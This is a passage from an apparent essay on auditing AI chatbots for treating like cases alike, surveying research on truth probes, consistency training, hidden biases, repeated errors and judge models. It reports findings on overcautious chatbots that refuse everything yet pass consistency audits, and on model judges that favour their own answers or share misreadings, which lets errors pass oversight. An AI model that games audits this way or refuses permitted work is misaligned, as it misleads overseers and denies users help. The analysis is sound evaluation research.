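[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²,

averaged over all the questions, where p(yes) is the probability for the version that ends in "Yes" and p(no) the probability for the other. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises it unless one of the two probabilities is close to 0.

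If this worked for "Does this question call for a clinician?", an auditor could learn how the chatbot classifies A and C using only logic. Burns and colleagues thought it might work because few features of a model other than truth were likely to meet both conditions. In their tests on ten datasets, the probe's average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for answers taken from the models' outputs. They also showed one model, UnifiedQA, a series of wrong answers before each question. The accuracy of its outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy did not fall.

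Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet the conditions perfectly. Let h be 1 for the questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest, and take a probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. Then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0,

min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

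The total is zero for every question, which is the lowest a sum of squares can be. The proof works equally well if h stands for "the right answer is yes", "the question is misspelled" or "the speaker says she is a nurse". For the chatbot's four questions, all sixteen predicates used to prove the ugly duckling theorem pass the test. Requiring consistency between an answer and its negation therefore leaves the auditor with the same choice among features that she had when she tried to measure overall similarity.

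The theorem shows that such probes can exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A real probe can only compute weighted sums, so it cannot pick out every possible feature. Farquhar and colleagues accepted this and ran experiments to see which features probes find in practice.

In one experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt at random. Probes that had classified the reviews well now did no better than chance. Many of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, each prompt described an expert called Alice and stated whether she thought the review was positive. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, largely regardless of the review.

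The probes sometimes learned Alice's view even when the prompt described only her general attitude and never gave her opinion on the case. In one topic-sorting task, the prompt described how she felt about companies. For texts about companies, nearly half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search learned her view, although they differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

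When the researchers plotted the activations, they could see groups for positive and negative reviews inside the larger groups for Alice's opinion. A defender of the method could therefore reply that the activations still contained the information about the reviews. But an auditor can choose between these groupings only if she already knows she is looking for the review's sentiment and not Alice's opinion.

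### What newer methods have changed

Later methods can do much better. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization, which has a model label a whole set of examples and searches for the labels that fit together best. It scores a set of labels as

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Mutual predictability is high when the model can guess each label from all the others, which suggests that they all express one concept. The contradictions come from simple rules, for example that two different answers to a sum cannot both be right.

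A model trained on its own labels spotted mathematical errors and common misconceptions as well as one trained on correct answers. It was better than a model trained on crowdworkers' labels at judging which reply was more helpful and harmless, as measured against the majority verdict of four people. Wen and colleagues also used the method in training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

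These results are the best evidence that a model could supply a criterion. "Helpful" and "harmless" are at least as vague as "calls for a clinician", yet the model's labels were more useful than those of individual people. If a model has learned how most people apply a term, an auditor might be able to use its labels as a cheap substitute for a survey.

But Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which they expected the method to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and asked a model to judge which of two poems was better. The right answer was always the poem containing the word "sun". The model did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a general explanation. It proves that methods of this kind succeed when the model's prior expectations are close to the process that produced the data. It also describes the procedure as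 semi-supervised, because the model brings what it learned in its original training. A model can therefore find a criterion that was common in that training, but cannot discover a private one. If the company wants its chatbot to do no clinical work for anybody, including nurses, the model may be unable to discover that criterion either.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods to see whether Farquhar and colleagues' problem remained. They added distracting features to solutions of mathematical problems. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation and less than 2 with a change of tense. They suggest that the character's agreement lowered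 accuracy more because it is more prominent to the model.

The methods failed more badly on political statements. Each statement was either factually correct or incorrect, and each had a political leaning unrelated to its correctness. Even when the prompt specified correctness, almost every method produced labels that matched political leaning more closely than correctness. Naming the intended concept in the prompt was not enough for these methods to recover it.

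The most worrying result for vague rules comes from a test by Canavan and colleagues that mixed solutions to mathematical problems with normative political claims. A good method should give very high or very low scores to the solutions, which are right or wrong, and intermediate scores to the political claims, which have no definite answer. Every method they tested was about as confident on the political claims as on the mathematics. An auditor who got a confident internal verdict on the nurse would therefore not know whether the rule clearly covers her case or the method had failed to detect that the case was borderline.

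The study used Llama 3.1 models from 2024 and didn't include methods that retrain the model, such as Wen and colleagues', though it did include a related method that needs less compute. Later models or better methods may avoid some of these failures, but an auditor would have trouble telling whether they had, because people most want these methods where they have no correct answers to check against. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures there may go unnoticed.

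### Treating close activations as likeness

The auditor could count two questions as alike when they produce activations in the chatbot that are close together, instead of looking for the chatbot's opinion. She could then measure how alike any two questions are without choosing how much weight to give each feature.

Activations can be far apart even when the difference between the cases clearly shouldn't matter. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave language models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. In each pair, the income, credit score and loan were the same and only the applicant's name differed, with one name more common among Black Americans and the other among white Americans. The models approved both groups at the same rate. But in the paper's main model, Gemma 3, the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer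 and shrank only at the very end. An auditor who judged likeness by how close the activations were in those later layers might conclude that the applications were not alike.

Tripathy and Buckmann then tested whether this difference could affect decisions. When they added 5 to 40 times the average difference between the groups to the activations in certain middle layers, the model reversed almost all of the decisions they were trying to change. The effect was much stronger in one direction than in the other, and in another model this asymmetry was reversed. The experiment shows that the model can use this information when it is greatly amplified. It is weaker evidence that names influence ordinary decisions, which were equal on average between the groups.

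Other researchers deliberately make activations closer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) wanted to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They paired each question with a version that contained a cue, such as a remark that a maths expert usually picks a particular wrong answer. They first tried replacing the activations for the cued version with those from the plain question. This raised the rate at which a small Gemma model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. Replacing the activations at only one layer raised it to 65%.

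Their method, activation consistency training, teaches a model to produce similar activations without the overwriting. It minimises

loss = average over t and l of ‖h(t, l; cue, θ) − h(t, l; plain, θ₀)‖².

Here h stands for the activations at word-piece t and layer l, θ for the model's current weights and θ₀ for its weights before training. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences between two lists of activations. Because the target uses the old weights, training moves the activations for the version with the cue towards those for the plain question, rather than the reverse. Irpan and colleagues compared only the word-pieces at the end of the prompt that both versions share, because training on all positions made the model's behaviour unstable.

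The training reduced sycophancy in several models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It worked about as well as training the model to give the same written answer to both versions, so the researchers gained little on this problem by working with activations. Both methods required them to decide beforehand that the cue was irrelevant. They acknowledge this, describing the aim as teaching a model to ignore "certain irrelevant cues in the prompt".

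An expert's opinion about 2 + 2 is a safe choice of irrelevant cue. But suppose a parent adds to question A that the family doctor has no objection to melatonin. This has much the same form as the remark about the maths expert, yet in the earlier example of a precedent the doctor's approval was a reason to answer. If a developer used that sentence as the cue, the same formula would train the chatbot to disregard it, because the loss falls as the activations get closer, whichever difference the developer has chosen. The same would happen with "I am a nurse" or "she also takes a sedative".

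The developer must also choose where in the model to look. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, treat consistency training as a family of methods, each defined by the change made to the prompt, the part of the model to compare and the measure of distance. They added two methods, one of which compares how the model distributes its attention over the words of a prompt. That method did best on one test of sycophancy, and Irpan and colleagues' method did best on another. So closeness inside a model can be measured in several ways, and an auditor has to choose among them. Gautam and colleagues also cite a finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can reinforce a model's existing misalignment.

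### Finding the features that drive verdicts

The remaining possibility is to find which features change the chatbot's verdicts and treat those as relevant. An obvious first step is to search its activations for them. Tripathy and Buckmann tried this with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that people can often interpret. They could not trace the difference between the two groups of applicants to any particular feature.

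Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had more success without looking inside the model. Their program shows a language model about 30 applications and asks it to suggest features that might affect a decision. For each suggested feature, the program writes two versions of many applications, one with the feature and one without, and submits both to the model under test. It counts the pairs in which only the version with the feature succeeds and the pairs in which only the other version does. If one count is significantly larger, the feature influences verdicts. The program reports the feature only if the tested model's written reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the verdict changed.

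The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The program found effects of gender and race that earlier researchers had identified by hand, and other effects that they had not. In hiring, one model favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. In loan decisions, some models favoured fluent English and a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than for members of majority religions, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain features, the program detected 85% of these biases.

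This can turn up features that an auditor would not have thought to vary, but it does not replace her judgment. A language model has to suggest a feature before the program can test it. To discard pairs that differ in more than the intended feature, a second model has to judge which other differences might matter. The program also compares totals, so opposite effects can cancel, as in Priest's group averages.

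Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic influence on a decision, and leave the user to judge whether an influence is legitimate. Some of their findings need that judgment. Few people would defend approving a loan because of the applicant's religion, but an employer with Spanish-speaking customers might well want to favour Spanish speakers, even if it forgot to mention Spanish in the job description.

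Suppose an auditor skips that judgment and adopts the model's own criterion, counting a difference as relevant whenever it changes the chatbot's verdict. Any pair that gets different verdicts then no longer counts as a like pair, so the inconsistency rate is always 0. In the imaginary audit, the 50 nurse pairs with different verdicts would become evidence that the nurse's training is relevant, and even the 4 spelling pairs with different verdicts would show that spelling is relevant. Broome's redescriptions of outcomes removed inconsistencies between preferences in the same way.

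If she counted as relevant only the features that regularly affect the chatbot's verdicts, she could still detect erratic behaviour, such as a misspelling that occasionally changes a verdict. But she would excuse any prejudice that affected the verdicts regularly, as she would if she used the chatbot's verdicts to decide which way each factor should count.

Researchers who remove features from a model face the same choice in practice. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied models that screened job applicants. In simple tests, a written warning against discrimination kept the models nearly unbiased. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models'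 written reasoning did not reveal this bias.

Karvonen and Marks then averaged the activations for texts about each of two groups, such as men and women, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. For each new application, they moved the activations along this direction to the midpoint between the groups. This typically reduced the difference in interview rates to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%. The directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios, but the method also worked on real CVs. It also reduced the effect of indirect clues, such as membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 3.7%.

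The researchers chose race and gender beforehand, with good reason, since hiring law and ordinary morality both condemn using them. Nothing in the activations marked them as the features to remove. A company could build and remove a direction for "says she is a nurse" in the same way, and perhaps make its chatbot treat A and C alike. It could also do this for "takes a sedative" and make the chatbot treat D like A, which might harm a child. Perhaps a clinic ought to keep even the direction for gender, which a hiring firm ought to remove.

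Someone might object that this draws too sharp a line between what a model treats as relevant and what is relevant. People often learn what matters from a skilled practitioner who cannot explain her decisions. If a chatbot trained on the replies of thousands of good clinicians was more cautious when a parent mentioned that the child snores, an auditor who had never thought about snoring would have a reason to look into it. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that models learn some standards of this kind.

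A model's criterion can be evidence, as the objection says, but its value as evidence depends on how well the model makes such decisions, and the auditor can't learn that from the same activations. Karvonen and Marks's models had presumably also learned from a lot of competent human writing, and nobody concludes from their verdicts that race is relevant to an IT job. The auditor could ask a paediatrician whether snoring matters when a child takes melatonin. In the nurse's case, the auditor can tell the company how often its chatbot treats a claim of medical training as a reason to answer, and whether the policy the chatbot states when asked includes this. The company may not have known either fact, and knowing them may make it easier to decide whether such a claim is relevant.

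## Whether a consistently wrong model passes

Suppose the company does decide about the nurse and gives the auditor a complete account of which questions are alike under its rule. According to the objection, that is all she needs. But the chatbot could pass her audit by giving the same verdict on both questions in every pair, and still be wrong on every question.

### What like pairs cannot exclude

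Say that the company's account sorts 200 questions into ten groups of like cases, and that the chatbot either answers or refuses each question. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible patterns of verdicts, a number with 61 digits. To get an inconsistency rate of zero, the chatbot must give the same verdict throughout each group. It has two options per group, so with k groups the number of patterns that pass perfectly is

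2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ᵏ,

which is 1,024 when k = 10. The audit excludes nearly every possible pattern, but if the rule requires a definite verdict in each group, only one of the remaining 1,024 is right. The others include refusing everything, answering everything, and the exact reverse of the right pattern. Each pattern that passes has a reverse that also passes, and if one is right about seven groups, its reverse is right about the other three. On average, then, the patterns that pass are right about half the groups, which is no better than tossing a coin for each group.

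Chatbots don't pick up patterns at random, and one trained on a great deal of human writing is unlikely to reverse every verdict. But if one did, an auditor could not detect it from pairs of like cases alone, however many they collected.

To exclude the wrong patterns, she needs anchor cases, whose correct verdicts somebody has established independently of the audit. One anchor settles the verdict for its whole group, so she needs only ten anchors instead of 200.

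She needs fewer anchors if she also knows which way the relevant features count. Suppose she can arrange the ten groups in a single order, from the weakest case for refusing to the strongest. By the logic of precedent, a chatbot that refuses one group must refuse every group after it. Only 11 of the 1,024 patterns satisfy this, because the chatbot can start refusing at any of the ten groups or never refuse. If she also requires different verdicts on the first and last groups, 9 remain, and these differ only in where the chatbot draws its line. Two anchors are then enough, one in the last group the chatbot answers and one in the first it refuses. If both verdicts are right, so are all the others. But if the chatbot draws its line in roughly the right place, those two groups are likely to contain borderline cases, whose correct verdicts are the hardest to establish.

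### Four errors and four tests

A consistently wrong model applies a mistaken criterion, threshold or verdict. It may rely on an irrelevant feature or ignore a relevant one. It may weigh the right features but set the threshold wrongly, so that it refuses too readily or not readily enough. Or it may count a reason to refuse as a reason to answer.

To see which tests detect these errors, suppose the company has ruled that the chatbot should answer the parent's question whether it is spelled well (A) or badly (B). In D, where the child takes a sedative, the chatbot should refer the parent to a clinician. It should also answer the question about which gland produces melatonin. The table shows how five chatbots would do.

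| The chatbot's error | Questions it answers | Like pair: A and B | Positive control: gland question and D | Precedent test | Anchor case: A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gland, A, B | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Relies on spelling | Gland, A | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Ignores the sedative | Gland, A, B, D | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Sets the threshold too low for refusing | Gland | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
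| Counts medical risk as a reason to answer | D | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| *What the auditor must assume* | | Spelling is irrelevant | Some difference between the two questions is relevant | Which side each listed feature favours, and that unlisted features don't matter | The right verdict on A |

The chatbot that counts risk the wrong way passes the positive control because that test only requires the verdict to change. The auditor could require the verdict to change from an answer to a referral, but she would then have to state the correct verdict on each question, which would make both questions anchor cases. The precedent test also catches the chatbot that relies on spelling, because A and B have the same factors if spelling isn't on the list.

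Different errors can produce the same replies. A chatbot that ignored sedatives but refused every question about safety would answer only the gland question, as the overcautious chatbot does, and would pass the positive control. An anchor case makes no explicit assumption about which features are relevant, but it tests only the verdict it covers. As an anchor case, A would not detect the chatbot that ignores sedatives, but D would.

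The nurse's question, C, can be placed in this table only after someone decides whether her training matters. Until then, we can't tell whether a chatbot that answers only the nurse is relying on an irrelevant feature, or whether one that refuses both her and the parent is ignoring a relevant one.

Software testers have used similar tests for some time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) describes a method for testing language software that includes invariance tests, where an edit should leave the output unchanged, and directional tests, where an edit should change the output in a certain way. Neither needs a list of correct outputs. The method also includes "minimum functionality tests", which are simple examples with known answers and so work like anchor cases.

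Passing a test that varies one irrelevant feature is little evidence that a model ignores others. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that language models used as judges can give almost perfectly consistent verdicts when they repeat a comparison (reliability above 0.95) while strongly favouring an answer because of its position. A judge that always prefers the first answer will give the same verdict each time it sees the answers in the same order. An auditor would notice the bias only if she swapped the answers, and to do that she would first have to think of order as a feature worth varying.

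### Errors that a model repeats every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often language models repeat the same mistake. They took a model's most likely answer to a question, then drew 15 more answers with some randomness. When the first answer was wrong, they called the error self-consistent if all 15 others had the same meaning as the first, and inconsistent if any differed.

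They tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these made up a growing share of the mistakes. An auditor who only repeated questions would find fewer errors in each successive model, even if stable mistakes were as common as before.

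Tan and colleagues then tested methods of detecting errors. They scored each method by its AUROC, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. One method, semantic entropy, sorts several answers to a question by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. Another is a probe trained on the model's activations. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, the results were:

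| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the words in the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |

The fall in semantic entropy's performance was predictable, because the method detects errors by measuring variation in the model's answers, and the researchers had selected errors on which the answers did not vary. It scored slightly worse than guessing, presumably because the model's right answers varied a little more than these wrong ones. The fall in the probe's performance is more informative, because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't require the activations to resemble those for a correct answer.

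The probe still did much better than guessing, so an internal audit can detect some errors that repeated questions cannot. But Tan and colleagues trained it on answers they had already marked right or wrong. Those labels are easy to get for trivia, while for a rule about medical advice somebody would have to supply many anchor cases before the probe could be trained.

These were factual questions put to models from 2024, but newer work on small models has found similar results. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers to which models assigned a probability of at least 0.95, and found that over 68% of the errors persisted through ten further samples. Agreement among the samples separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another. A measure of how much probability remained on other words did better, at 0.686 and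 0.732. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) similarly argue that existing tools for finding false statements "detect consistency, not correctness".

### Consistent mistakes in applying rules

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, tested three newer models on applying a rule, which is a different task from recalling facts. The rule was exact enough to have an answer key. Each model received a table of gene statistics and had to select genes by stated thresholds, ten times for each prompt. Riasat compared the selections using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of twenty genes that share five score 5/35, or 0.14.

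In one task, the three models had to choose the top twenty genes from a borderline range. Each model chose the same genes in all ten of its runs. Compared with the correct list, GPT-5.2 scored 0.14, Gemini 3 scored 1.00 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.00. In another task, Claude returned twenty gene names per run that did not appear in the table.

Riasat also gave the models two versions of a similar prompt. Claude returned the same list both times, while GPT-5.2's lists had a Jaccard index of 0.74 and Gemini's only 0.08. An auditor who treated the prompts as a like pair would have ranked Claude first and Gemini last, the reverse of their order by accuracy on the borderline task. But she might have been wrong to treat them that way, because one prompt emphasised statistical significance and the other the size of the effect. This was a small study by one researcher using one table, so it shows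 that the more stable model can be the less accurate one, but not how often this happens.

Some mistakes about rules also run in one direction. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested eight models on 225 scenarios in which a rule has exceptions and the exceptions have exceptions, and compared their verdicts with those of a program that applies such rules mechanically. In March 2026, every error was a wrongful rejection of an eligible applicant or a valid claim. Claude Opus 4.6 got 10% of one set of scenarios wrong in March but 1.5% in April, and later tests also found wrongful approvals. A model that overlooks the same exception for every applicant treats like applicants alike. To catch this error, an auditor would need a positive control that adds the exception, or an anchor case whose correct verdict depends on it.

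For vague rules, the hardest result to interpret comes from Thailand's bar examination. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models mark the same 15 essays using the same official regulation and model answers. The examiners and models largely agreed on ten essays, for which the regulation prescribed the marking. The other five answered a question that the regulation did not fully cover. Some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decided the case, and the regulation did not specify whether such reasoning was "good" or "unusable". Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 marks out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

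The models did not divide in this way. On the disputed answers, 22 of the 26 models gave average marks in or near the majority's range, and three had averages between the two ranges. One came close to the stricter examiner's marks, but not consistently. Across all 15 essays, three leading models had an agreement score of 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the examiners scored 0.36.

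Akarajaradwong and colleagues regard both readings of the regulation as legitimate, so it would be wrong to call the 22 models mistaken. But someone who saw only the models' marks would probably conclude that the regulation was clear. The researchers add that people usually choose a model as a judge because it agrees with a panel of experts, and that this method favours models that share the majority's reading. An auditor who used such a judge to determine which verdicts were correct could treat a borderline case as an anchor case without noticing.

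### Errors that models share

A second model might catch mistakes that the first would repeat indefinitely, and Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They therefore showed each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined its results with those of a probe on the first model's activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the detection score on self-consistent errors in science from 0.79 to 0.87. Larger models from a different family tended to help most. When Qwen2.5-72B checked a smaller Qwen model, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's activations.

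Other studies suggest that a second opinion is much less independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices would match a third of the time. On a second set of 349 models and harder questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, but so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which compared only models from different developers, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

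These figures are compatible with Tan's 9.6% because the two studies counted different sets of questions. Tan and colleagues counted every question the first model got wrong, including those the larger model got right, while Kim and colleagues counted only questions both models got wrong. Free answers also allow more varied mistakes than three wrong options do. A second model is therefore much more useful when it can answer a question the first cannot than when neither can.

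Shared errors also reduce the value of a panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of nine model judges were correlated and found an average of 0.391, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. If φ is the average correlation and k the number of judges, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. For the nine judges this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the value of another panel of ten at 3.51 independent judges, and reports that changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

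The problem also occurs in law. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three models used to judge the quality of legal reasoning agreed with one another, but their shared pattern of judgments differed from human judgment.

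When models all disagree with a human label, the label is not always right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected 84 cases that one automated judge had confidently got wrong. Three language models repeated its errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, against about 121 expected. One possible explanation the paper considers is that the written criterion clearly pointed to one answer and the human label differed from it. If a rule is vague and ten models all disagree with an expert, an auditor has to consider that the expert may be applying something that isn't in the rule.

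### A developer's model and its own judge

The problem of shared errors takes a different form when models are tested against developers' written rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow the rules that their developers publish. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 questions for each rule, the tested model answered them, and a judge model decided whether each answer complied. In the main comparison, each model judged its own answers. Ahmed and colleagues call the result three-way consistency, because it compares a developer's rules, its model's answers and its model's judgments. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. Google's score is hard to compare with the others because the rules used for Google came from a 2022 paper about an earlier system, Sparrow.

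If a model condemns a quarter of its own answers, some of the answers broke the rules or some of the judgments misread them. A high score is more ambiguous. Suppose the chatbot thinks a sedative makes no difference and answers the parent in D. If it ignores the sedative again as judge, it will report that the answer complied. A model that applied any one of the 1,024 patterns faithfully in both roles would score 100%.

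Ahmed and colleagues also averaged the verdicts of judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the scores were similar, which suggests that models were not simply favouring their own answers. Later evidence on this is mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that judges were modestly more lenient towards models from their own family, though this did not substantially change how the models compared. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 models favoured their own answers, 9 were biased against them and 3 showed almost no bias.

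Adding outside judges does not remove a misreading that all the judges share, and one of Ahmed and colleagues' examples may be a case of this. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm required models to try to prevent it, but also to give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. The judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues thought the judges had followed the narrow wording and missed the spirit of the rule. Here the judges' agreement made good answers look like violations, but a shared misreading could also make bad answers look compliant. Ahmed and colleagues also blamed the wording, so the judges may have correctly read a badly written rule.

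A model can also fail to match a published rule because it was shaped by a different version of that rule. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) notes that OpenAI updates its Model Spec and its models on separate schedules, and that outsiders do not know which version shaped a given model. OpenAI has since published its own questions and method for measuring how well models follow the document. An outside auditor can use these to repeat OpenAI's measurement, but she would need verdicts that people had reached independently to find out whether OpenAI and its models share a misreading.

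### Whether anyone claims that consistency is enough

Defenders of consistency audits can answer that nobody claims consistency is enough. Ahmed and colleagues say a model should "at minimum" agree with a developer's own judge. *Reliability without Validity* calls a judge's agreement with itself necessary but insufficient. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers who used inconsistency to detect errors had already admitted that the method misses consistent errors. An audit that finds 14 split pairs has still found 14 problems, even if others remain.

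The reply is fair to these researchers. It also answers the objection that consistent error makes audits worthless, because an audit can be useful without detecting every kind of error. But people can rely on consistency for more than its defenders claim, especially when they use an audit to choose or improve a model.

A company might test two chatbots on a set of questions, half of which it wants answered. One chatbot refuses everything, so it is right half the time and has an inconsistency rate of 0. The other is right 95% of the time, with errors scattered at random. The chance that it treats two like questions differently is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.095, so it fails an audit with a tolerance of 0.05. If the company chose by the audit alone, it would buy the chatbot that refuses everything. A positive control, like those Priest used with the bank complaints, would correct this mistake, but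 it would not stop the company from preferring a chatbot with a steady but badly placed threshold.

Some evidence suggests that real models can present such a choice. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* tested whether each of ten models applied a concept in the same way when it produced an answer and when it later evaluated that answer. More consistent models were more likely to reproduce mistakes that doctors had confirmed, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on a medical exam. This result held only in comparisons between models. Knowing that a model was especially consistent on one topic, such as triage, did not help predict whether it would make mistakes on that topic. With only ten models, other differences between them could explain the pattern. It also weakened considerably without one of the twelve consistency tests, and the researchers could not fully separate consistency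 from a tendency to say yes. The study is a reason not to assume that the more consistent model is safer, but it is weak evidence that consistency itself does harm.

Training a model to pass carries a similar risk. Rewarding a chatbot for treating like cases alike can move it towards any of the patterns that pass, just as Liao and colleagues could have made their judge consistent by making it either stricter or more lenient. If the chatbot had correctly answered A but refused B, training might teach it to refuse both. The inconsistency rate would fall even though the number of wrong verdicts had risen, and the auditor would no longer see the different responses to A and B that could have revealed a problem.

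## How much assurance a passed audit gives

When a company's chatbot passes an audit, the auditor can say surprisingly little about how many of its verdicts are right, though she could say more if it had failed.

### What split pairs imply about errors

Suppose that every question has one right verdict, either to answer or to refuse, and that both questions in a like pair share it. If the chatbot answers one and refuses the other, it has made exactly one mistake. If it treats them alike, it has made no mistakes or two. Let n be the number of separate pairs, k the number of split pairs, and m the number in which both verdicts are wrong. The chatbot has then made k + 2m errors in 2n verdicts, so its error rate e is

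e = (k + 2m) / 2n = d/2 + m/n.

The auditor knows the inconsistency rate d but not m, which could be anything from 0 to n − k. All she can conclude is that

d/2 ≤ e ≤ 1 − d/2.

The chatbot that split 14 of 200 pairs has an error rate between 3.5% and 96.5%. A chatbot that split none could have any error rate from 0 to 100%. The range narrows as a chatbot splits more pairs, and one that splits every pair is wrong exactly half the time.

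An auditor with many versions of one case can get a better lower limit on the error rate by counting the minority verdicts. Suppose that 12 of 36 versions of a complaint win a payment. Whichever decision is right, at least 12 verdicts are wrong, or 33%. Halving the rate at which pairs of versions disagree gives a limit of only 23%. Priest's disagreement rates of 2.6–6.3% imply that at least 1.3–3.2% of the payment decisions were wrong, if every complaint had one right decision and the rewriting preserved it.

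That last condition matters because a mistaken pairing can look like an inconsistency. If up to a fraction q of the pairs are not really alike, the lower limit falls to (d − q)/2. With up to 5 mistaken pairs among the 200, the auditor can be sure of only 9 errors in 400 verdicts, or 2.25%. With up to 14, she can't be sure of any.

Chance also limits what she can say about questions she hasn't tested. If she finds no split pairs in a random sample of 200, she can be 95% confident that the chatbot would split fewer than about 1.5% of all such pairs. A larger sample would lower that limit on inconsistency, but it wouldn't limit how often the chatbot's answers are wrong.

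### When the rule permits either verdict

The lower limit disappears if a rule permits more than one verdict. In *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, Marmor (2004) applied the principle that like cases should be treated alike only to court decisions that the relevant reasons do not fully determine. He thought the principle redundant for other decisions, as Westen did.

One of Marmor's examples is an armed robber for whom any sentence between eight and twelve years would be proportionate. Another is a choice between two options that nobody can rank, one better for the economy and the other better for the environment. The third involves dishonesty, a vague moral concept. A teacher may encourage a troubled student by slightly exaggerating her achievements, and nobody can identify the point at which the exaggeration becomes dishonest. Marmor argues that if two courts decide such a case differently,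 it doesn't follow that either decided wrongly.

An auditor should therefore leave these pairs out when she calculates the minimum number of errors. Suppose that in 6 of the 14 split pairs the rule permits the chatbot either to answer or to refer the parent to a doctor. The other 8 pairs imply at least 8 errors in 400 verdicts, or 2%. The verdicts in the 6 borderline pairs are arbitrary but not wrong, because the spelling determined which of two permissible replies the parent got.

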